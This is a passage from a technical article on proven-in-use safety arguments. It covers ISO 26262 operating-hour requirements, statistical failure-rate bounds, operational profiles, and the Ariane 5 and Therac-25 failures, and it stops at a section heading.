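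A shutdown is also hard to overlook, so counting shutdowns avoids much of the trouble with software problem reports. Appendix K is less strict about changes to the product than a rigorous statistical argument would be. For approval up to 120 minutes, a fleet with a shutdown rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify if the manufacturer lists corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02. The manufacturer gets credit for the expected effect of these repairs, and later reports show whether they worked.

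Manufacturers can also seek approval before an aircraft has any service experience. They then need more evidence from design and testing, including an engine test of 3,000 start-stop cycles. They can combine the two methods as well.

The measured rate supports a much stronger claim about losing both engines, provided that they fail independently. Suppose an aircraft is always three hours from an airport and each engine shuts down at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance that either engine shuts down in a given hour is 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the chance that the other follows within three hours is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Together these give

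4 × 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Real flights spend much of their time closer to an airport, which lowers the figure. But contaminated fuel could stop both engines, and so could a maintenance mistake repeated on each. US rules therefore generally forbid airlines from doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit. A fault in the identical software of the two engine controllers could also stop both, and the rate of single-engine shutdowns does not measure how often that would happen to both at the same time.

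## The proven-in-use argument for car components

A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, accumulate more than a million operating hours a day. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets manufacturers use such experience in a proven-in-use argument under the conditions in clause 14 of Part 8.

The standard adapts IEC 61508 to cars and replaces the SIL with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest). Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could control it. They then write a safety goal for the event and give the goal an ASIL. In an example from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the hazard is an airbag that goes off unexpectedly, and the safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that requires it.

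### The candidate and the credit

In the standard, a "candidate" is whatever the manufacturer wants credit for. Schlummer (2012) explains in *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie* that a candidate can be a whole system, a function, a piece of hardware or software, or even a single result of development work, such as an algorithm or a test specification. Its definition and conditions of use must be identical or very close to those of something already in service. For example, a manufacturer may want to put an existing control unit into a new model, or use a commercial product not designed for cars.

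The credit replaces development work on the candidate itself. For a control unit, that could be its entire development under the standard, but for a test specification it is only the work of writing that document. The manufacturer must still do the hazard analysis, because the ASIL determines how much operating history the argument needs. A candidate without an ASIL must meet the requirements for ASIL D. If the argument fails, the manufacturer must develop the candidate in the normal way.

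Schlummer thinks the argument can be used for older components, since the standard lists them among the candidates. Some experts see no use for it, because the standard exempts systems that were already in production or development when it came out. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) supports Schlummer, because it covers changes to older systems and their integration with new ones. An older brake controller may therefore need the argument if it moves to a new model, but not if it stays in its old one.

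### Changes to the candidate or its surroundings

The manufacturer has to identify every change to the candidate and assess its effect on safety. Changes include new requirements, added functions, software corrections and new development tools. Changes to configuration or calibration data also count if they could affect a safety goal. An engine controller with identical code but different calibration values may therefore count as changed.

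The analysis also covers changes to the candidate's surroundings, such as a new position in the car or an update to a component that communicates with it. If the manufacturer can show that a change has no effect on safety, the earlier record still applies. The reliability of the result depends on how well the engineers can predict the effects of a change.

### Observable incidents

An observable incident is an event that the manufacturer can observe, that the candidate causes, and that has the potential to violate a safety goal. It does not have to injure anyone, and the candidate does not have to fail completely. Schlummer objects that "potential" is imprecise, since almost any fault has some potential to cause harm.

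ISO's airbag example shows why the definition of an incident matters. The design has two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits, and the airbag deploys only if both circuits close. If one closes by mistake, the airbag stays in place and the driver notices nothing. One engineer might count this as an incident because half of the protection against accidental deployment is gone, while another might not because the airbag didn't deploy. At ASIL D, a single incident doubles the operating time required, so the manufacturer should settle the definition before looking at the data.

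ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions and excludes the nominal performance of a system. Suppose the camera for an emergency braking system works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. No component is faulty, so the event falls under ISO 21448, which deals with risks from functional insufficiencies (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). A perception system could miss many pedestrians and still have no observable incidents under clause 14.

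### Hours required for each ASIL

The manufacturer adds up the operating hours of all the cars that contain the candidate. Each unit must have been under observation for at least a year. The required total comes from the chi-squared formula with a confidence level of 70%:

*t*(service) = *t*(MTTF) × χ²(0.7; 2*f* + 2) / 2

Here *f* is the number of observable incidents, and *t*(MTTF) is the mean time to failure that the manufacturer must demonstrate. This mean time is 1 divided by the permitted incident rate. With no incidents, the chi-squared value is 2.41, so the required time is 1.2 × *t*(MTTF).

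| ASIL | Permitted incidents per hour | Hours without an incident | Hours for interim credit | Vehicle-years for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁶ | 30,000 |
| B | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁷ | 300,000 |
| C | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁷ | 300,000 |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁸ | 3 million |

The permitted rates come from the 2010 text that Schlummer analysed, which dates from shortly before the first edition. Analog Devices finds the same formula and confidence level in the 2018 edition. It calculates that a rate of 10⁻⁷ requires 12 million hours at that level, compared with 30 million at 95% confidence. The standard gives no reason for setting the same limit for ASIL B and ASIL C.

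The interim credit is for a candidate that has had no incidents but has not been in use for long enough. The manufacturer may use a limit three times as high, which reduces the required hours to a third. Schlummer calls this factor of three a safety factor, although it makes the requirement easier to meet, and notes that the standard does not justify it.

A candidate with incidents can still qualify, but one incident raises the ASIL D requirement to 2.4 billion hours, and ten raise it to 12.5 billion. According to Analog Devices, the count includes both random hardware failures and systematic ones, whereas IEC 61508 uses the same mathematics to show protection against systematic failures. A broken solder joint therefore counts as much as a software fault, even though the software fault is present in every car.

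### What 70% confidence gives up

A candidate whose true incident rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of completing the required hours without an incident. Over the longer period required for 95% confidence, its chance would be 5%. If the true rate is twice the limit, the chances fall to 9% and 0.25%. The lower confidence level requires 60% less operating time but accepts many more candidates whose incident rates are somewhat above the limit.

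Interim credit adds to this risk. A candidate whose rate is three times the limit for full credit has a 30% chance of passing the interim requirement.

The confidence level makes the largest proportional difference to the required hours when there are no incidents. A 95% claim then takes 2.5 times as many hours as a 70% claim, compared with about 1.4 times as many when there are ten incidents. Schlummer observes that 90%, 95% and 99% are the usual levels in practice. For ASIL D without incidents, they would require 2.3, 3.0 and 4.6 billion hours, respectively.

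The strict permitted rate for ASIL D offsets the low confidence level. A record of 1.2 billion hours is four times what Annex D of IEC 61508 requires for SIL 3 at 95% confidence, but less than half what it requires for SIL 4. At 95% confidence, the same record would support an incident rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Schlummer also sees a contradiction in the standard's wording, which refers to a lower confidence level although the formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The wording and the formula are consistent if the lower bound applies to the mean time to failure, since a longer time to failure means a lower failure rate.

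### Three million vehicle-years

The car industry customarily assumes 400 operating hours a year when no better data are available. At that rate, 1.2 billion hours is about three million vehicle-years, or three years of driving by a million cars. A French reliability standard, RDF 2000, uses 500 hours, which would reduce the total to 2.4 million vehicle-years.

Makers of plant equipment rarely have enough units to reach such totals. The 200 shutdown valves in the earlier example accumulate 1.75 million hours a year and would need nearly 700 years. According to ISO, IEC 61508 is aimed at "singular or low volume systems", while cars are a mass-market product. A part installed in five million cars accumulates two billion hours a year, even though each car is in use less than 5% of the time.

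Schlummer nevertheless considers the limits impractical. He imagines a manufacturer that builds 30,000 cars of one series a month, a volume he calls utopian, and gets field data only during a two-year warranty. He calculates that with one incident at ASIL D, the manufacturer would need 76 months of production. This looks too short. Each car contributes at most 800 hours under warranty, so reaching 2.44 billion hours would take about three million cars, or at least 102 months of production. Even without an incident, it would take at least 50 months. A manufacturer can shorten the wait by combining several series that use the same part.

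Schlummer is less convincing when he compares cars with aircraft. He thinks it unreasonable to apply aviation's 10⁻⁹ target to cars, because airlines have enough flight hours to demonstrate it and car makers do not. But 1,000 airliners that each fly 4,000 hours a year would take 300 years to accumulate 1.2 billion hours.

Frequent software updates would remove much of the advantage of a large fleet. If a million cars receive a new version every three months, each version gains only about 100 million hours, which is not quite enough for full credit at ASIL B. The manufacturer would then have to show that the updates did not affect safety before it could combine the hours from different versions.

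### Warranty and dealer records

Manufacturers have large databases of warranty claims, but they built them mainly to settle payments with dealers. Schlummer describes several ways incidents can be missing from them or hard to identify. Owners may take their cars to independent workshops, whose repairs never reach the manufacturer's database. A dealer may also blame the wrong component. Repair codes can be too general, such as "electrical fault" when the safety argument depends on one specific sensor error.

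The most serious incidents may be especially easy to miss, since a car wrecked in a crash may never go to a dealer for repair. If the records contain only half of all incidents, a clean record has to be twice as long to support the same claim, which means 2.4 billion hours at ASIL D.

Fault codes stored in the car's control units give more detail, and engineers can match them to warranty claims by the vehicle identification number. But a technician may record the same fault several times by reconnecting the car to a diagnostic device, or cause new fault codes during the repair, so someone has to decide which entries represent real incidents.

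Schlummer cites experience that up to 20% of entries can be unusable because of input errors. Some records have a repair date before the car was built, and in others the person entering the data confused kilometres with thousands of kilometres. Analysts have to remove implausible entries, but this may also remove real incidents. If they still count the operating hours of those cars, the incident rate will look too low.

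Salako and Muhammad studied a similar problem with software that decides whether an automated car should intervene. The log may record that the software made a mistake without showing whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A vague repair code creates similar uncertainty about a car component.

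The operating hours are also an estimate, because warranty databases usually record mileage instead. If cars run for 300 hours a year but the manufacturer assumes 400, a claimed 1.2 billion hours is really 900 million. Schlummer therefore works with the distribution of annual mileage. In one of his sample datasets, half the cars travelled no more than about 20,000 km a year, while about a tenth travelled more than 50,000 km. Counting the cars built instead of the cars sold also exaggerates the total hours.

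Schlummer's main objection to the standard's method is that it assumes a constant incident rate. Complex electronics can have many early failures, and all components may eventually wear out. The standard calls for additional measures in such cases but does not specify them. Two years of warranty data cover only about 800 hours of each car's operation, whereas a car that lasts 15 years may run for 6,000 hours. Adding more cars to the record does not provide evidence about the later years. Schlummer proposes using field data to estimate how the rate changes over time.

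### Use in practice and the third edition

There are no reliable public figures for how often manufacturers use clause 14 or for which parts. Schlummer found the standard's limits practically impossible to meet for low-volume series, and tested his alternative method on a real example from the car industry. The limits are easiest to meet for parts at ASIL A or B that many models share and that rarely change. Part 8 has separate clauses for qualifying software components and evaluating hardware elements, so a manufacturer with too few operating hours may have another way to reuse a part.

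Newer cars may make the argument harder to apply. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) points out that ISO 26262 originally dealt with distinct systems such as braking and steering, whereas manufacturers now combine many functions in central computers. The boundary between a candidate and its surroundings is then less clear.

The third edition will probably keep the argument, since the scope of ISO's draft of Part 8, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), still includes it. The scope does not show whether the 70% confidence level, the permitted rates or the interim credit will change. One catalogue lists 14 October 2026 as the start of voting on the draft, but a July timetable from the consultancy Omnex (2026) put that stage in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. HORIBA MIRA had expected publication in late 2027.

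## Ariane 5 and the match between past and future use

IEC 61508, IEC 61511, DO-178C and ISO 26262 all give credit for operating history only if the new use resembles the old one. The best-known case of a mismatch is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the launch sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the rocket swerved off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked without trouble on Ariane 4.

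The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that operators could resume an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They had needed this ability once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the function stayed in the software and ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

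While it ran, the program calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert. The unit's processor then shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

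A backup unit should have taken over, but it had identical hardware and software and had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. The Board blames a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. A backup unit protects against those, but not against a design fault that both units share.

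### The part that past success played

Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail in this way. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly because the unit's computer had a workload target of 80%. They also believed that these three values were either physically limited or well within a safe margin. This argument relied on physics rather than the operating record. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

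Past success seems to have mattered more in later decisions. The Board presumes that engineers kept the alignment function because they thought it unwise to change software that "worked well on Ariane 4". In 1992 the project also decided to simulate complete flights with software models instead of the real units. It reasoned that the units were already fully qualified as equipment and that connecting them would make the simulation less precise and more complicated. The Board considered these reasons technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification or previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

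Schäbe and Braband attribute the reduced testing to a qualitative proven-in-use argument. The Board's account supports a weaker claim, since previous use is not among the reasons it lists for the 1992 decision. Testers could have run the missing test by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory. According to the Board, this would have exposed the fault.

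The record was also far too short for a statistical claim. Schäbe and Braband count 116 Ariane 4 missions and assume that the unit worked perfectly for an hour in each. From 116 hours, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.026 per hour, about 2,600 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Their count runs to 2003, so the engineers had even less experience in 1996. On Ariane 4's trajectory the horizontal bias could not reach the limit, so more flawless launches would still have provided no evidence about larger values.

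### The profile formula

The operational profile makes it possible to calculate how much a change of use matters. Suppose an analyst sorts all possible demands into classes, so that each demand belongs to exactly one. Let *p*ᵢ be the proportion of demands in class *i*, and *q*ᵢ the probability that the software fails on a demand of that class. The overall probability of failure on demand is then

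*Q* = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ

The *q*ᵢ depend on the software and the *p*ᵢ on how people use it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that the reliability of AI models depends on the user in the same way.

Consider software that fails on one in 1,000 inputs of a certain class and never on any other input. If one in a million inputs belongs to that class, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per demand. If one in a hundred of a new user's inputs belongs to it, the probability rises to 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵, so the same software fails 10,000 times as often. The change was more extreme on Ariane 5. No earlier flight had too much horizontal velocity for the software, but the first Ariane 5 launch did, and the software was certain to fail on such a flight.

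In practice nobody knows the *q*ᵢ, but an analyst can still calculate a bound from a failure-free record if it shows how many demands fell in each class. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, explain how. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of past demands in class *i*. At 95% confidence, a clean record limits the sum of *n*ᵢ*q*ᵢ to about 3.0. The worst case for the new user is that the whole of this allowance belongs to the class that has become most common relative to its past count. This gives

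*Q* ≤ 3.0 × max(*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is now the proportion in the new use. If the two profiles match, the formula reduces to the familiar 3.0/*n*. If they differ, the bound increases by a scale factor equal to the largest ratio of new frequency to old frequency in any class.

Suppose the software in the example has completed 100 million demands without a failure, which it had about a 90% chance of doing. With the old profile, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁸. Only about 100 of those demands belonged to the class that causes trouble, so for the new user the bound is 3.0 × 10⁻²/100, or 3 × 10⁻⁴. This bound is weak but correct, since the true probability is 10⁻⁵. To get back to 3 × 10⁻⁸, testers would have to run about a million failure-free demands of that class.

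Past and future inputs do not have to be identical, but the analyst needs to know how often each class of input will occur and has to assume that the mix within each class stays the same. A single class for all launches would have hidden the difference between the Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 trajectories.

### Differences that nobody recorded

The formula works only with classes that somebody has thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood give two examples where the new use differs from the recorded use in a way the assessor might never suspect.

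Some critical software has a maintenance mode that lets a technician inspect its internal data. The output in this mode is useful to the technician but rarely right for the software's normal job. A specific combination of inputs switches the mode on. The developer knows the combination, but a client who wants to reuse the software may not. The developer's records usually leave out maintenance sessions because the sessions seem unrelated to normal operation.

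Suppose the client's plant matches the record in every other respect but produces that combination once in 10,000 demands. The software will fail almost every time the combination occurs, which adds about 10⁻⁴ to the probability of failure and alone rules out SIL 4. Past frequency also doesn't predict how often someone might produce the combination on purpose. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that an insider who knew it could use it to disable the software almost continually.

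Their other example is software that stopped working when assessors switched on a GPS jammer. It had no function that needed to know its location and used no library known to rely on GPS. A GPS signal had presumably been present throughout the operating history, so nobody had a reason to record it. If so, the log contained no demands made without a signal, and a longer log or finer classes of demand would have had the same gap.

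The client could, in principle, discover the maintenance mode by asking the developer, who knows about it. The GPS dependence is harder to discover because the developer sincerely believed it did not exist. The assessors found it by deliberately changing the system's surroundings, which is a better way to look for unknown dependencies than reading the log.

### Measuring the profile

John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, developed the operational profile into a practical method. To build a profile, an analyst lists the main tasks a system performs and estimates how often users will request each one. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) explains that the profile was originally meant to make testing as realistic as possible and to have reliability measurements reflect that realism.

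Musa describes the method in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, with an example adapted from a call-forwarding service at AT&T. Processing fax calls accounted for 17% of use, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. Within each task, the testers chose at random among groups of inputs that make the program behave differently. Musa says the frequencies are usually not hard to find, because a product's business case already contains estimates of its use, and earlier releases and field data can supply others. He also thinks a profile with errors is far better than none.

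This advice is good for dividing 500 tests among the functions of a telephone service, but it is less reassuring for a safety claim, because the most important classes may be too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency well. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a class that an analyst expects once in a million demands, with an uncertainty of one in 10,000. If the class is as common as that uncertainty allows, the bound increases about a hundredfold.

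They suggest extra tests of rare classes as a precaution. In their example, testers run 3,000 failure-free tests over five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. The 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is 0.001. If the rarest class increases from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 0.051 by their formula (0.040 by an exact calculation). With 300 extra tests of that class, the bound is at most about 0.002, whichever class increases by ten percentage points. With 300 extra tests of every class, or 1,500 in total, it stays at 0.001. The extra tests protect only against increases in classes on the list.

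### Rescaling by code segment

Another approach is to measure how often each part of the program runs instead of classifying the inputs. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) begins with a bound for software whose developers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. They will probably have corrected a fault that causes frequent failures early on, while a fault that causes very rare failures adds little to the failure rate. The worst fault is between these extremes, and after *T* tests it adds at most 1/(*eT*) to the probability of failure on the next test, where *e* is about 2.718. If the program started with *N* faults, the total is at most *N*/(*eT*).

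When the use changes, Bishop multiplies this bound by a scale factor:

*S* = Σ (*L*ⱼ/*L*) × (new execution rate of segment *j* / old execution rate of segment *j*)

Here *L*ⱼ is the number of lines in segment *j* and *L* is the number in the whole program. For example, a program might have three ten-line segments, the first of which always runs and then leads to one of the other two. If 99% of tests took one branch and the new use splits evenly between the two, *S* is (1 + 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01)/3, or about 17. If the tests had been evenly split, *S* would be 1 for any new use. Bishop calls such a test profile "fair", but doubts that anyone could achieve a perfectly fair one for a realistic program.

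He tried the method on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor, using three ways of generating inputs at random. The scale factors were:

| Inputs in testing | New use: evenly spread | New use: mostly extreme values | New use: mostly central values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mostly extreme values | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Mostly central values | 115 | 346 | 1.0 |

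Tests with mostly central values left some of the program's boundary checks almost unused, so any other use could expose faults there. The program had 12 known faults, which bounds its probability of failure at about 4 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 tests, and multiplying by a scale factor of 346 raises the bound to 0.15. Bishop measured how often each known fault caused a failure and calculated the effect of switching from central to evenly spread inputs. The probability of failure rose sharply but stayed within the rescaled bound. Results were also consistent with the method for a second program, which the European Space Agency had used to analyse antennas.

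Bishop's method requires an estimate of the number of faults, but not identical inputs or even a list of input classes. It assumes that each fault is in a single code segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. Bishop acknowledges that the last assumption is open to challenge, because the values that reach a segment can change while its execution rate stays the same. This happened on Ariane 5. The alignment function ran for 50 seconds in flight mode on both rockets, so the scale factor for the faulty conversion would have been close to 1, and the method would have given no warning. The method is better suited to faults in rarely used code than to faults in constantly running code that appear only when an input value increases.

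### Staying within the old conditions

If the new use is hard to characterise, its designers can sometimes restrict it to conditions that the record covers, for example by limiting a machine's speed, keeping the old settings or disabling a maintenance mode. They can do this only if someone wrote down the old limits. The specification of Ariane's inertial unit did not mention any restrictions that followed from the unit's design. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted a statement of such restrictions to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and thought that it would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. The Board also recommended that reviewers identify every assumption in the code about the values it receives.

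Ariane 5 could not fly like Ariane 4, but its engineers could have switched off the alignment function at lift-off. The Board's first recommendation was to do this. Removing a function that the new use does not need is often easier than showing that it works in that use.

Restricting inputs to the old range prevents surprises from entirely new inputs, but the frequencies of inputs within that range can still change. In the earlier example, the class that rises from one in a million inputs to one in a hundred stays within the old range. The analyst therefore still has to compare frequencies or apply a scale factor. The system also needs a safe response when an input exceeds the limit; Ariane's inertial units detected the excessive value but responded by shutting down.

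### Claiming that the new use is easier

A supplier may instead argue that the new conditions are no more demanding than the old ones. The inputs then do not have to match, provided that the overall probability of failure is no higher. The profile formula shows that it will be no higher if demands move only from classes where the software fails more often to classes where it fails less often. But the supplier seldom knows which classes those are, so the argument usually depends on engineering judgment.

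In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate the effect of doubt about that judgment. They imagine a driverless car that has covered 69 million miles in city A without a fatal accident. Given the assessor's strong prior belief in the car's safety, this record is just enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe there as a human driver. The maker wants to make the same claim for city B.

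| Confidence that city B is no more dangerous for the car | Further miles needed in city B without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident in the comparison between the two cities, the car needs more than twice as many miles in city B as it needed in city A. The assessor's prior belief was about city A and applies to city B only through that comparison, and miles driven in city A cannot remove the remaining 20% doubt about the comparison.

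Such a comparison also has to include the conditions that matter for the software. Ariane's inertial units passed environmental tests harsher than the conditions engineers expected on Ariane 5, but none of those tests included Ariane 5's trajectory.

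## Therac-25 and incomplete failure reports

An operating record can mislead if it leaves out failures. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdose or its complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits, government files and letters.

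Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, and 11 hospitals in the United States and Canada used one. It treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak electron beam. For X-ray treatment, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, producing X-rays that passed through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the stronger beam reached the patient without that equipment, it could deliver more than 10,000 rads instead of the usual 200 or so.

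On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and left out some of that hardware. It adapted the software from an older machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors, stating that simulator tests and use in the field had reduced them. This was an informal appeal to operating history, unsupported by any count of hours or failures.

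### Six overdoses and their first explanations

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | First explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | Disease or a normal reaction to treatment |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty microswitch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown | "Cause unknown" |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Electric shock |
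| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Up to 25,000 | A software fault |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | A second software fault |

The patient in Marietta told the technician at once that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, the company's engineers told him it could not.

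At Hamilton the display showed that the patient had received no dose, so the operator kept pressing the proceed key. AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a microswitch that sensed the turntable's position. AECL modified the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. It did not mention that anyone had been hurt when it wrote to four American users asking them to check the turntable by eye.

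The claimed safety improvement made the next overdose harder to recognise. Staff at Yakima found a striped burn on a patient's hip and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement in safety.

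AECL also told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no earlier overdoses, according to Fritz Hager, the physicist there. The hospital put its machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and the second Tyler accident followed four days later. Hager and the operator then reproduced the failure. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays, corrected it to "e" for electrons, and finished editing within eight seconds, while the software was still setting the magnets. The software missed the correction and combined beam settings for X-rays with the turntable position for electrons. AECL's engineer could reproduce the failure only after Hager told him to type quickly.

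The fault behind the last accident was in a safety check. The software marked the check as necessary by adding one to a counter instead of setting it to a fixed value. Occasionally the counter overflowed to zero, and the software skipped the check.

### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same fault on his Therac-20. Whenever new students started using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week, then stopped for months. Leveson and Turner describe how Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription triggered the same software fault. The hardware circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the fault had been only a nuisance.

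The absence of overdoses on the Therac-20 was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but AECL reused the software without the interlocks. It is unclear how far the company relied on the earlier record, since its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. But an assessor who looked only at injuries would have seen a clean record. A log of blown fuses would have been more useful, because each one could have resulted from a software failure that did no harm.

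The final repair in 1987 included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable. Leveson and Turner quote Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who could not say that all the software faults were gone but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. He also noted that the machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident.

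### The record before the first accident

Schäbe and Braband ask what a proven-in-use argument could have supported on 2 June 1985, the day before the first overdose. Nobody has published the Therac-25's operating hours, so they assume 20 unit-years between 1983 and 1987, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which gives 100,000 treatments. They assume half of these came before the first accident, and then refer to the 50,000 treatments as 50,000 operating hours. They compare this figure with the 300,000 failure-free hours that correspond to the upper limit of SIL 1.

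A treatment is not an hour, and the result depends on what the analyst counts. The table uses the same ten unit-years and the 95% formula:

| What the analyst counts | Exposure | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per treatment | 50,000 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| An eight-hour working day | 20,000 hours | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| One minute of beam per treatment | 830 hours | 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour |
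| Treatments | 50,000 treatments | 6 × 10⁻⁵ per treatment |

All three hourly figures are above 10⁻⁵, so they miss SIL 1, which supports Schäbe and Braband's conclusion. A careless supplier could wrongly claim SIL 4 by looking up the last row's figure, 6 × 10⁻⁵, in the column for failures on demand. That column is for functions that act less than once a year, and this machine treated 20 patients a day.

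Under the same assumptions, all six accidents fell in the second half of the exposure. If they had occurred at a constant rate, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Operators may have triggered the editing fault more often as they learned to type faster, or earlier overdoses may have gone unrecognised. The assumed figures are too rough to distinguish these explanations from chance.

Schäbe and Braband also assume a working system for handling complaints, which AECL did not have. By early March 1986 three patients had been overdosed, and nobody had attributed any of the overdoses to the software. An assessor who relied on the company's conclusions could have added nine months of apparently failure-free operation to the software's record.

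### How failures drop out of a record

A failure enters a usable record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as a failure, attributes it to the right item, reports it, and keeps the report. All of these steps went wrong with the Therac-25. Its radiation detectors could not measure the concentrated beam correctly and indicated a low dose, so the patients' reactions were the only real warning. The machines also stopped so often (one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days) that operators paid little attention to another error message. Investigators wrongly blamed a microswitch for one accident and an electric shock for another. The law did not require hospitals to report injuries, and the FDA apparently learned of the Marietta accident only after those in Tyler. Marietta had also disabled its treatment printout, and the machine kept no audit trail.

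Let *r* be the probability that a failure gets through all five steps. If each step works 80% of the time, *r* is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 60%, *r* is about 0.08.

Suppose that failures follow a Poisson process with rate λ, and that each one enters the record with probability *r*, independently of the others. The recorded failures then follow a Poisson process with rate *r*λ. The probability of an empty record after *T* hours is e^(−*r*λ*T*), and setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% bound

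λ ≤ 3.0 / (*r* *T*)

If people record only one failure in ten, engineers need 300 million hours without a recorded failure, instead of 30 million, to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The assessor needs a justified lower limit for *r*, since an average can mislead. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.01, its average is 0.1. But if the true value is 0.01, a bound based on the average is ten times too low.

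Some types of failure are also easier to miss than others. If failures of type *i* occur at rate λᵢ and are recorded with probability *r*ᵢ, an empty record limits only the sum of *r*ᵢλᵢ to 3.0/*T*. In the worst case, all the failures are of the type recorded least often, so if people record 90% of one type and 1% of another, the bound on the total rate is 300/*T*. If they never record some type, no amount of operation can bound the total rate. Somebody has to look for that type deliberately, as plants do when they proof-test shutdown valves.

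The formula also applies to the Therac-20's interlocks if the analyst counts only injuries. Suppose the interlocks stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous beams. Then *r* is 0.001, and *T* hours without an injury support an upper bound of only 3,000/*T* on the software's rate of dangerous failures. On a machine without interlocks, all of those failures would reach patients.

### Reporting rules for medical devices

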